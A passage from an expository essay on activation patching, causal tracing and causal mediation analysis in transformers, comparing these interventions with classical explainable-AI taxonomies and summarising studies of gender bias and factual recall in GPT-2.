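# Causal interventions on activations and the classical taxonomies of explainability

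## How classical taxonomies sort explanations of a model

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that aims to help people understand why a model produces its outputs. Textbooks and surveys of XAI sort methods by whether the model is simple enough to understand as it stands, whether the method needs access to the model's internals, and whether it explains one prediction or the model's general behaviour. Since about 2020, another group of methods has developed alongside this literature. A researcher runs a neural network, overwrites one of its internal values partway through, lets the computation finish, and compares the output with the one the network would otherwise have given. Activation patching, causal tracing, path patching and interchange interventions all work this way, and the usual taxonomies have no named category for them. They may yield a distinct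 kind of explanation, or they may just be familiar attribution methods applied to a network's parts instead of its inputs.

### From tokens to logits

Most of the networks that researchers study this way are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many interpretability experiments because it takes little compute to run, each vector has 768 entries. Every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which passes through the layers in order. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting it.

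Two kinds of unit do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a wide bank of neurons and adding the outcome. If we leave out some normalisation steps, a layer does this at position *t*:

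$$m_t = r_t + \sum_h A_h(r_1,\dots,r_t), \qquad r'_t = m_t + \mathrm{MLP}(m_t)$$

Here *r* is the stream as it enters the layer, *Aₕ* is the output of head *h*, and *r′* is the stream as it leaves. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix to get one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Given "The Colosseum stands in the city of", a well-trained model assigns its highest logit to "Rome".

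An activation is any value or vector that the network computes while processing an input, such as the residual stream after layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum", the output of a single head, or the value of one neuron. The network recomputes its activations for each input, using the same weights. Since every unit contributes by addition, one can split the final vector into a sum of terms and see how much each term adds directly to the logit for "Rome". But a head that adds almost nothing to the logit directly can still matter a great deal, because later heads compute from what earlier heads have added. To find this indirect influence, one has to change something, such as an activation, and observe what else changes.

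### Setting a variable and observing it

Causal modelling, above all the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, supplies the vocabulary for such changes. A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, an equation that gives its value from the values of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), replaces the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaves every other equation alone. Intervention is usually contrasted with observation. The probability of rain is high given a low barometer reading, but pushing the needle down with a finger does not change the probability of rain. Air pressure drives both the needle and the weather, and the finger overrides the effect of pressure on the needle.

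A neural network is already a causal model in this sense, and an unusually convenient one. Its designers specified the form of every equation, training set the parameters, and researchers can run the same input as many times as they like. A researcher with access to the network can therefore compute the effect of an intervention, whereas epidemiologists usually have to infer it from data in which nobody intervened. The expression *f*(*x*; do(*h* = *h\**)) denotes the network's output on input *x* when the internal state *h* is set to *h\**, regardless of what the earlier layers computed.

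The same notation covers changes to the input. An input variable has no causes inside the model, so setting it just means running the model on another input, which anyone who can query the model can do. Setting an internal state, however, requires access to the computation and may put the network into a combination of states that no input would produce.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

Interventions on activations have most in common with the family of methods called input attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the task as taking a model *f* and an input *x* with *d* features, and returning a vector of *d* numbers that distributes credit for the prediction among the features. A feature might be a pixel, a word or a field on a loan application.

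The most direct procedure is occlusion. Replace feature *i* with an uninformative value (a grey patch, a blank token, an average), run the model again, and take the drop in output as the feature's score:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

Occlusion gives misleading scores when features are redundant. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a film review contains "dreadful" or "boring" and 0 otherwise, and a review contains both words. Removing just one of them leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives each word a score of zero, although together they account for the whole output.

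Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over contexts. For every subset *S* of the other features, one measures how much the output changes when feature *i* joins the subset, and then takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*N* is the set of all features, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are present. In the film review, "dreadful" raises the output by 1 when added to an empty review and by 0 when "boring" is already there, so its score is the average, one half. "Boring" gets the same score, and the two scores add up to the full difference the words make together. Computing exact scores requires evaluating every subset of features, over a million for 20 features, so the widely used SHAP software relies on approximations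 and on shortcuts for particular model types.

The formula does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey list three common answers, which are to replace absent features with draws from a reference distribution, to replace them with a single fixed baseline, or to average the model's predictions over inputs that share the features that are present. They point out that drawing replacements is a hard intervention, while averaging over matching inputs conditions on what is observed, and that the two agree only when the features are statistically independent. This is the same distinction as in the barometer example. Averaging over matching inputs can give credit to a feature that the model ignores completely, because that feature correlates with one the model uses.

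Integrated gradients needs a model with usable gradients and a baseline input *x′*, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and accumulates the sensitivity of the output to each feature along the way:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral by summing over dozens or hundreds of points on the line. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*). For a smooth version of the film-review classifier, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *x*₁*x*₂ with a baseline of zeros, the integral again gives each word one half. A plain saliency map takes less computation because it uses only the gradient at the input. Lipton (2016) observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map.

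To explain one prediction, LIME generates random neighbours of the input (for a text, copies with some words deleted), runs the black box on each, and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs, giving closer neighbours more weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes the general method, in which any interpretable model can serve as the local one.

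These procedures often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey attribute the disagreement to choices built into each method (the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution, the rule for passing relevance backwards) that users rarely see. They also warn that most attribution scores are associational and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That warning is right for claims about the world. Lowering the income field in a credit model does not show what would happen to an applicant who lost her job, because losing a job changes many other fields too. But an occlusion result is already causal as a claim about the model, because someone changed an input and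 observed the effect on the output.

### Molnar's map

Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* (third edition, 2025) gives the textbook version of the classical taxonomy. The chapter *Methods Overview* first separates interpretability by design from post-hoc interpretability. Interpretability by design restricts training to models that people can follow, such as linear regressions, short decision trees and rule lists. Post-hoc methods are applied after training, whatever the model. Molnar divides them into model-specific methods, which analyse parts of the model, and model-agnostic methods, which examine how its outputs change with its inputs, without looking inside it. He then divides the model-agnostic methods into local methods, such as LIME and Shapley values, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which describe average behaviour over a dataset.

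Interventions on activations have an obvious address on this map. They come after training and they analyse parts of the model, so they are post-hoc and model-specific. But that is also where the map stops branching. Molnar draws the local/global line only under the model-agnostic heading, and organises the chapters on neural networks by question instead:

- What features did the network learn?
- How did each pixel contribute to a particular prediction?
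- Which concepts did the network learn?
- How can we fool the network?
- How influential was a training data point for a given prediction?

None of these questions concerns the effect of replacing an activation. To study learned features, researchers typically search for inputs that strongly activate a chosen neuron, so they change the input and measure the activation rather than changing the activation and measuring its effect. Input attribution methods estimate pixel contributions. Fooling a network means changing its input, and the influence of a training example concerns the effect of changing the training data. The question about concepts comes closest, because its best-known method, TCAV, measures how sensitive an output is to a small shift of a layer's activations in the direction of a concept.

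Like the newer methods, the classical model-agnostic methods intervene. Molnar writes that they all follow what Scholbeck and colleagues named the SIPA principle in 2020: sample from the data, perform an intervention on the data, get the predictions, and aggregate them. His example is permutation feature importance, which takes a sample of records, shuffles the values of one feature among them, runs the model on the shuffled records, and compares the average error with the original error. If the error hardly changes, the model was not relying on that feature.

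Activation patching fits the SIPA steps if one word is changed. It takes some prompts, intervenes on an *activation*, gets the predictions, and averages over the prompts. Intervening therefore cannot be what makes the newer methods different. Any difference must lie in where the intervention happens or in what conclusions the result supports. The place differs by definition, because SIPA methods change data, which is why, as Molnar says, they don't need to look inside the model.

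### The axes that other schemes use

Other surveys classify explanations differently, and some come closer to internal states than Molnar does. Their most widely shared distinction is between models that are intelligible in themselves and explanations added later. Lipton associates transparency with the question "how does the model work?" and post-hoc explanation with "what else can the model tell me?" He recognises transparency at three levels: a person can step through the whole model in reasonable time (simulatability), each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning (decomposability), or the training algorithm is well understood (algorithmic transparency). Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest these levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. *Interpretable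 ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses them to sort its candidate models.

Interventions on activations do not fit neatly into the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation. They happen after training, which makes them post-hoc, but their purpose is to find out how the model works, which Lipton files under transparency. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes them harder to classify. It defines transparency as concerning how a model functions internally, and post-hoc explanations as concerning how it behaved, without seeking to reveal how it functions. An experiment on an attention head investigates internal functioning, so it is not a post-hoc explanation in this sense. It does not make the model transparent either, because on the same account a model or component is transparent only when a person can comprehend its functionality in its entirety. Lipton called the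 division useful for organisation but not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to uncover the significance of parameters.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) counts among the crucial distinctions a separate one between model-agnostic methods, which work on any model, and model-specific methods, which work only on some. Some of the literature defines the problem in a way that rules out access to internals. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* poses it as reconstructing an explanation from the decision records that a black box produces, and these records contain no activations. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, complains that the leading architectures keep changing, so a method that counts as model-agnostic because it works on every current model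 may later count as model-specific.

The local/global axis concerns how much of the model's behaviour an explanation covers, and nearly every scheme has it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, define global interpretability as following the entire reasoning that leads to all possible outcomes, and local interpretability as understanding the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, connect the choice to the task. A scientist looking for general patterns needs a global account, while a rejected loan applicant needs a local one. An activation patch on one pair of prompts gives a local explanation, and an average over a thousand pairs gives a broader one. This does not distinguish patching from other local methods, because LIME and all the others can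 be averaged the same way, as Søgaard notes.

Other schemes sort explanations by what the user receives. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish six kinds of post-hoc explanation: text, visualisations, local explanations, examples, simplified replacement models and feature relevance. They describe feature relevance methods as scoring a model's "managed variables". If hidden states count as managed variables, activation patching is a feature relevance method and needs no new class. Guidotti and colleagues sort by the problem to be solved: designing a transparent model from the start, explaining a whole black box, explaining one outcome, or inspecting the black box. The 2021 survey describes inspection as producing a visual representation of how the black box works. A heat map of patching results over layers and tokens would fit that description if it is read generously.

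Doshi-Velez and Kim are a special case because their main taxonomy sorts ways of *evaluating* explanations: with real users on real tasks, with people on simplified tasks, or with a formal proxy and no people. They also list factors that might distinguish tasks and methods. The task factors include the user's available time and expertise, both of which Guidotti and colleagues also use. The most relevant factor here is the form of the cognitive chunks, their term for the basic units of an explanation, such as raw features, derived features or prototypes. An attention head could be such a unit. Recording this would show that an explanation is in terms of heads, but not whether the researcher had changed the heads or only observed them.

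The second taxonomy that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues build, for deep learning only, includes layerwise explanations, representation vectors and attention among its criteria, so the classical schemes do not ignore internals altogether. These headings identify the part of the network that an explanation concerns, but not whether anyone intervened on it.

### How near the schemes come

*A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that reference or propose taxonomies and finds only three distinctions that they share: stage (before or after training), applicability (any model or specific ones) and scope (local or global). Otherwise, some taxonomies sort methods by how they function, some by the result they deliver, some by a set of independent conceptual dimensions, and some by a mixture. Speith proposes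 combining them, with stage, applicability and scope as a base and functioning, result and output format as further dimensions. A method may fall into several categories of one dimension.

Functioning is the dimension to test, because Speith defines it as the way a method extracts information from a model. His categories are perturbation, leveraging the model's structure, modifying the architecture, and combining other explanations. He describes perturbation as slightly changing the model's *inputs*, and leveraging structure as exploiting properties of the particular kind of model, for example by using gradients. Activation patching perturbs something and depends on the network's structure, so the natural choice is to give it both labels. Its full classification would then be post-hoc, model-specific, usually local, by perturbation and structure, yielding relevance scores.

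DeepLIFT, an input attribution method that passes relevance scores backwards through a network, is classified as perturbation-based in one of the taxonomies that Speith compares and as structure-leveraging in another. Integrated gradients is classified as structure-leveraging in the first and perturbation-based in the second. Under the most inclusive of these schemes, overwriting a hidden state therefore has the same classification as attributing an output to input pixels.

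Søgaard's taxonomy groups methods that change a network's internals with methods that only read them. He proposed it after finding faults in ten existing taxonomies, and it has two dimensions. A method is global if it fits parameters to a sample of data, and local otherwise. It is backward if it passes gradients or relevance scores back through the network, and forward otherwise. This separates activation patching from integrated gradients, since patching itself needs only forward passes. But his examples of global forward methods include both the pruning and manipulation of attention heads, which change the network's internals, and probing classifiers, which only read activations. His formal definition of a forward function allows parts of the input to be perturbed or deleted before the run. The function returns the values of all the layers, but the definition does not allow for changing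 any of them during the run. On a strict reading, activation patching cannot be built from his three types of function unless the patched network is treated as a new model.

The table below compares activation patching with three older procedures. None of these taxonomies sorts explanations by the questions in the last two rows.

| | Occlusion | Integrated gradients | Reading attention weights | Activation patching |
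|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | after training | after training | after training | after training |
| Applicability | any model | models with gradients | models with attention | networks open to internal changes |
| Scope | one prediction, or an average | one prediction, or an average | one prediction, or an average | one prediction, or an average |
| Form of result | relevance scores | relevance scores | relevance scores | relevance scores |
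| Direction of computation | forward | backward | forward | forward |
| *What does the researcher change?* | the input | the input, along a path | nothing | an internal state |
| *What does the result claim?* | the output changes this much without the feature | this share of the output difference belongs to the feature | the head gives this weight to the position | the output changes this much when the state takes another value |

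One could isolate activation patching by combining the existing axes and classifying it as forward, model-specific and perturbation-based. This works only if "perturbation" includes changes to activations, and one must then distinguish perturbations of inputs from perturbations of internal states, which is the axis the taxonomies lack.

Four of these papers use the word "causality", in three senses. Lipton, like Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, discusses the hope that an interpretable model will suggest causal relationships in the data, for instance between smoking and cancer. For Doshi-Velez and Kim, an explanation has causality if the change in output that it predicts under a perturbation will occur in the real system. Guidotti and colleagues use the word for a model whose behaviour responds to controlled changes in the input. None of the four uses it to mean that one internal state of the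 model influences another. Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition would suit such a claim, since an intervention can prove the explanation wrong, but they list causality as one of several things people want from machine-learning systems and do not sort explanations by it.

The other candidate is fidelity, which Guidotti and colleagues measure by how often a simple stand-in model gives the same outputs as the black box. A stand-in can pass this test while computing those outputs in an entirely different way. Speith suggests fidelity as a possible extra dimension for taxonomies, in the broader sense of how well an explanation represents what goes on in the model, and adds that methods with access to internals tend to do better. This dimension would grade explanations by accuracy but leave open whether an explanation is a division of credit, a description, or a hypothesis with further consequences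 to check.

### What "missing" can mean

At its weakest, the claim that the classical taxonomies leave out interventions on activations means that no class is named for them. That is true of Molnar's map, Lipton's and Guidotti's schemes, the six post-hoc types and Speith's combined scheme, though some newer surveys have added a class for methods that work on internals. The missing name shows little, because "post-hoc, model-specific" plainly covers these methods. An awkward fit also shows little, because other methods fit awkwardly too. Speith found LIME under three different labels and no agreement on where to put TCAV or counterfactual explanations. Of the six methods that several of Søgaard's taxonomies mention, four are classified inconsistently. Molnar closes his overview with cases that blur his own distinctions. For example, multiplying each feature of a linear regression by its coefficient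 and subtracting the average effect gives Shapley values, so a model that is interpretable by design yields the output of a model-agnostic method.

"Missing" can also mean that no chapter teaches the methods. Judging by the five questions in its part on neural networks, Molnar's book has no such chapter. He says in the *Introduction* that he chose established methods and basic concepts over the newest ones because too much appears to keep up with all of it, which would explain the omission. One could argue that activation patching was established enough by 2025 to be included, but that is an argument about what belongs in a textbook. A new chapter could go into the existing part on neural networks without changing the taxonomy.

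The strongest sense in which the classical taxonomies have a gap here is that no axis separates causal interventions on activations from neighbouring methods. Some axes do cover a model's internals, including applicability, the units of an explanation, and the deep-learning criteria of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. Intervention is also covered by Speith's perturbation category and, outside the taxonomies proper, by SIPA. But the taxonomies have no axis for where the intervention takes place, or for whether the result is a score or a claim that further interventions could refute.

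This gap does not by itself justify a new category. Every taxonomy leaves out many possible distinctions, and some are unimportant, such as which programming language an explanation method is written in. The omission matters only if changing a model's internal state supports conclusions that changing its input cannot, which depends on how the experiments work.

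## Activation patching and causal tracing: replacing one internal state

Activation patching replaces one component's activation in a run of a network with the activation the same component had in a run on another input. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) lists "causal tracing" and "interchange intervention" as other names for the method. Other researchers use "causal tracing" only for a version that corrupts the input with noise, and use "interchange intervention" for patching that tests a hypothesis about what a state represents.

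### The procedure

For example, the clean prompt could be "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a good model completes with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".

1. Check that the two prompts differ only in the respect under study, and preferably that they have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Run the network on the clean prompt and save ("cache") its activations.
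3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
4. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved clean value. This might be the output of the MLP in layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name. Let the rest of the computation finish as usual.
5. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every other activation of interest.

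Each site needs its own patched run, so testing every attention head in GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per pair of prompts. Researchers working on large models therefore often estimate the effects from gradients instead.

An overwritten value can influence only later layers at the same position, through the residual stream, and later positions, through attention. Some results therefore follow from the architecture alone. Restoring the residual stream at the final position after the last layer always brings back the clean output, because the logits depend on nothing else. Restoring the stream at every position after any one layer does the same. Patching a position before the first differing word changes nothing, since the two runs are identical up to there. So in a sweep over layers and positions, the effect has to start at the words that differ and end at the final position, and the experiment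 can discover only the route between them.

The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that process the landmark. Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" helps locate where the network represents the prompt's language, even if the network looks up the city the same way in both languages. If both prompts are about political leaders, such as "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching misses any component that prepares for the answer to be a country, because its role is the same in both prompts. Ablating an activation by setting it to zero is less selective, because it removes everything the activation carried, including the information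 that the text is in English.

The procedure also works on inputs other than text. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) applies it to a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. The network first classified a recording of rain correctly. The researchers then ran it on the same recording, but replaced the output of the first MLP with the output that MLP had given for a vacuum cleaner. The logit for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction switched. Patching only the second MLP, or only the third, also switched the prediction.

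### Putting a number on the change

The probability of the correct answer is the obvious measure, but the softmax makes it uneven. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component which adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the logit started. Like Zhang and Nanda, they prefer the logit difference, here logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so they also add, roughly, to this difference. Zhang and Nanda rescale it by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

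$$\text{normalised effect}=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 units, so its score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it restored the clean result. The score is negative when a patch pushes the output further towards "Rome".

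Taking a difference cancels anything that raises both logits, such as a component that favours city names in general. But the difference also grows if a patch only lowers the logit for "Rome", so it helps to look at each logit separately too.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The theory behind patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. In one of Pearl's examples, a drug acts on a disease but also gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. The aspirin is a mediator, an intermediate variable that carries part of the drug's effect. In a network, the input corresponds to the drug and an internal state to the aspirin.

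Let *b* be the base input, the one on which the experiment runs, and *s* the source input, which supplies the replacement. Write *M*(*b*, *s*) for the measure when the network runs on *b* with the chosen state fixed at the value it has on *s*. *M*(*b*, *b*) is then just an ordinary run on *b*. The effects are:

$$\text{total effect}=M(s,s)-M(b,b)$$

$$\text{indirect effect}=M(b,s)-M(b,b)$$

$$\text{direct effect}=M(s,b)-M(b,b)$$

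The total effect is the change when the whole input switches from *b* to *s*. Activation patching measures the indirect effect, which is the change when only the mediator switches. The direct effect is the change when the input switches but the mediator keeps its old value, so it covers every route that avoids the mediator.

One might expect the direct and indirect effects to add up to the total. But subtracting the direct effect from the total gives

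$$M(s,s)-M(s,b)$$

and this is the effect of patching in the opposite direction, with a run on *s* that receives the state from *b*. The sum comes out right only if the patch has the same effect in both directions. In a linear model it always does. In a neural network there is no such guarantee.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this framework to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured bias as the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". For this prompt, the probabilities were about 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined effects as proportional changes, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

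They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, which they ran on five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest model. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias comes from training, not the architecture.

To find the mediators, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and replaced individual neurons at that word with the values they had for "man". Replacing about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small, chosen for their large individual effects, matched the effect of replacing them all. More than half of these neurons were in the embedding layer or the first layer after it. This is limited evidence about where the bias arises, because the embedding is the network's code for the word, and replacing all of it amounts to typing "man" instead of "nurse".

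The more informative experiments, on attention heads, swapped "she" for "he" in sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the probabilities of the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The mediators were the heads' attention weights. In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six heads the search picked were in layers 4 and 5. Most of the other 134 heads contributed little, but many counteracted the effect.

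Vig and colleagues also asked whether components act independently. For heads, the sum of the individual effects came within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3, which they describe as synergy. Some of this gap may come from measuring effects with a ratio of two probabilities. That ratio is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in logits multiply in the ratio. Ten neurons that each added 0.5 to the logit difference would have individual effects of about 0.65, summing to 6.5, and a joint effect of about 147, even with no interaction in the logits. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure, so the measure probably doesn't explain the whole gap, but the size of the gap still doesn't show how strongly the neurons interact.

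They were surprised that the direct and indirect effects of the heads added up to approximately the total effect. By the algebra above, patching those heads in either direction therefore had about the same effect. Two other left-to-right models, Transformer-XL and XLNet, showed similar patterns. Models trained to fill in masked words gave mixed results, and in BERT-large, whether the effect was concentrated in a few heads depended on how the researchers scored the continuations.

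### Causal tracing of factual recall

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where a language model retrieves facts. Their version, called causal tracing, needs no second prompt because the corrupted run uses the same text as the clean one, with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", they add noise to the embeddings of the "Space Needle" tokens, and the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle". They then restore the clean hidden state at one token and one layer, let the run finish, and record how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back. Repeating this for every token and layer gives a heat map of the recovered probability.

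In the terms used above, the corrupted run is the base and the clean run is the source. Writing P for the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{TE}=P_{\text{clean}}-P_{\text{corrupted}},\qquad \text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}-P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

The main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, and 1,000 factual prompts that the model completes correctly. Meng and colleagues ran each prompt with ten samples of noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the single hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, had an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, a little under half of the total.

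The heat map also showed strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers, but the architecture guarantees those, so the discovery was the site at the subject. The noise corrupts every token of a name, and restoring one token's embedding leaves the others corrupted. By layer 15, however, restoring a single vector at the end of the name has a strong effect, which suggests that the network has by then gathered information about the whole name in one place.

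Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately to compare their effects. Restoring a single output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, the average indirect effect then peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They also restored a hidden state while freezing the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this pattern. They inferred that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and tested this by editing the weights of one such layer.

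Individual prompts differ from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The peak isn't always at layer 15 either, since picking the best layer for each prompt, instead of one layer for all, raised the average restored probability to 19.5%. Meng and colleagues found similar traces in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), although attention in the first layers seemed to matter more in those models.

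This early result comes from a 2019 model, and later work has qualified it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the traces on Gemma-2-2B and finds the largest gap between freezing MLPs and freezing attention in layers 3 to 10. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that the effects concentrate in early attention layers in Qwen-based models, and in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. When the subject was a single token, the effect at the token right after it grew in all the models. Zhang and Nanda found that the location also changes when one corrupts the subject by swapping in another name instead of adding noise. The evidence therefore supports a site of factual recall only in particular models under a particular test.

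### Restoring clean states and inserting corrupted ones

Meng and colleagues put clean states into a corrupted run. Vig and colleagues did the reverse, putting states from the altered prompt into the run that showed the bias. Heimersheim and Nanda call restoring clean states denoising and inserting corrupted ones noising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric.

A network with two heads, A and B, shows why. Each head has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and neither affects the other. The table gives the output for three ways of combining them.

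| Output | Corrupted run | Clean run | Corrupted run with A restored | Clean run with A corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| maximum of A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| minimum of A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| average of A and B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the output is the maximum of the two heads, restoring A recovers the full output, because one head at 1 is enough, but corrupting A has no effect, because B is still at 1. A researcher who only inserted corrupted states would test A, then B, and conclude that neither matters. If the output is the minimum, restoring A has no effect while B is still at 0, but corrupting A brings the output down to 0. Of the three cases, only the average gives effects of the same size in both directions.

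The maximum case is what philosophers call overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient for the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the philosopher David Lewis's counterfactual theory of causation, which underlies these methods. In its simplest version, an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. When two sufficient causes are present, the effect depends on neither. Researchers could look for such cases by corrupting components in combination, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially.

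Running both noising and denoising takes much less work. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the two together to sort the connections in a circuit. It models an AND gate as the minimum of its inputs, an OR gate as the maximum, and an ADDER as the sum. Noising finds all the inputs of an AND gate but not all those of an OR gate, denoising does the reverse, and each finds all the inputs of an ADDER. A connection that only noising finds therefore belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, if the two searches are equally sensitive. In the language models studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates often joined paths that had different functions and were all necessary.

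Attribution scores can lose this information. With two heads, the Shapley value of A is the average of its effect when B is corrupted (the denoising result) and its effect when B is clean (the noising result). This average is one half in all three rows of the table, so it doesn't distinguish a backup from a joint requirement, although the two separate results do. The same two tests would also work on inputs, where they would reveal the redundant words in the film review.

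### What each direction licenses

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a successful denoising patch as evidence that the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a damaging noising patch as evidence that the state is necessary to maintain it. Sufficiency and necessity are both relative to the rest of the run here.

A component is "sufficient" only given everything that the corrupted run still supplies. In the Eiffel Tower example, this includes the sentence's grammar and whatever makes the network answer with a city, because the two prompts share them. A sufficient component may also depend on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already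 reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising identifies both components, as well as the embeddings of the two words.

"Necessary" here means necessary when the rest of the network stays as it is in the clean run and the state takes this particular replacement value. Another value might do more or less damage. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) note in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that using a value from another input, setting the state to a constant such as zero, and adding noise will pick out different kinds of components.

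A null result supports even less. If restoring a state has no effect, the behaviour may still require that state along with others. If corrupting it has no effect, another component may be doing the same job. The direction of the patch also matters. In the vacuum cleaner experiment, patching any one of the first three MLPs could switch the prediction from rain to vacuum cleaner, so each was sufficient in that setting. Testing whether the network needs any of them to recognise a vacuum cleaner would take a patch in the opposite direction.

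### The claim that one patch supports

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, write the result of a patch as a single expression. With *F* for the network, *x* for the input, *x′* for the input that supplies the replacement, and *h* for the hidden state at layer *ℓ* and token *t*, it is

$$d\Bigl(F(x),\;F\bigl(x;\,h_{\ell,t}(x)\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')\bigr)\Bigr)$$

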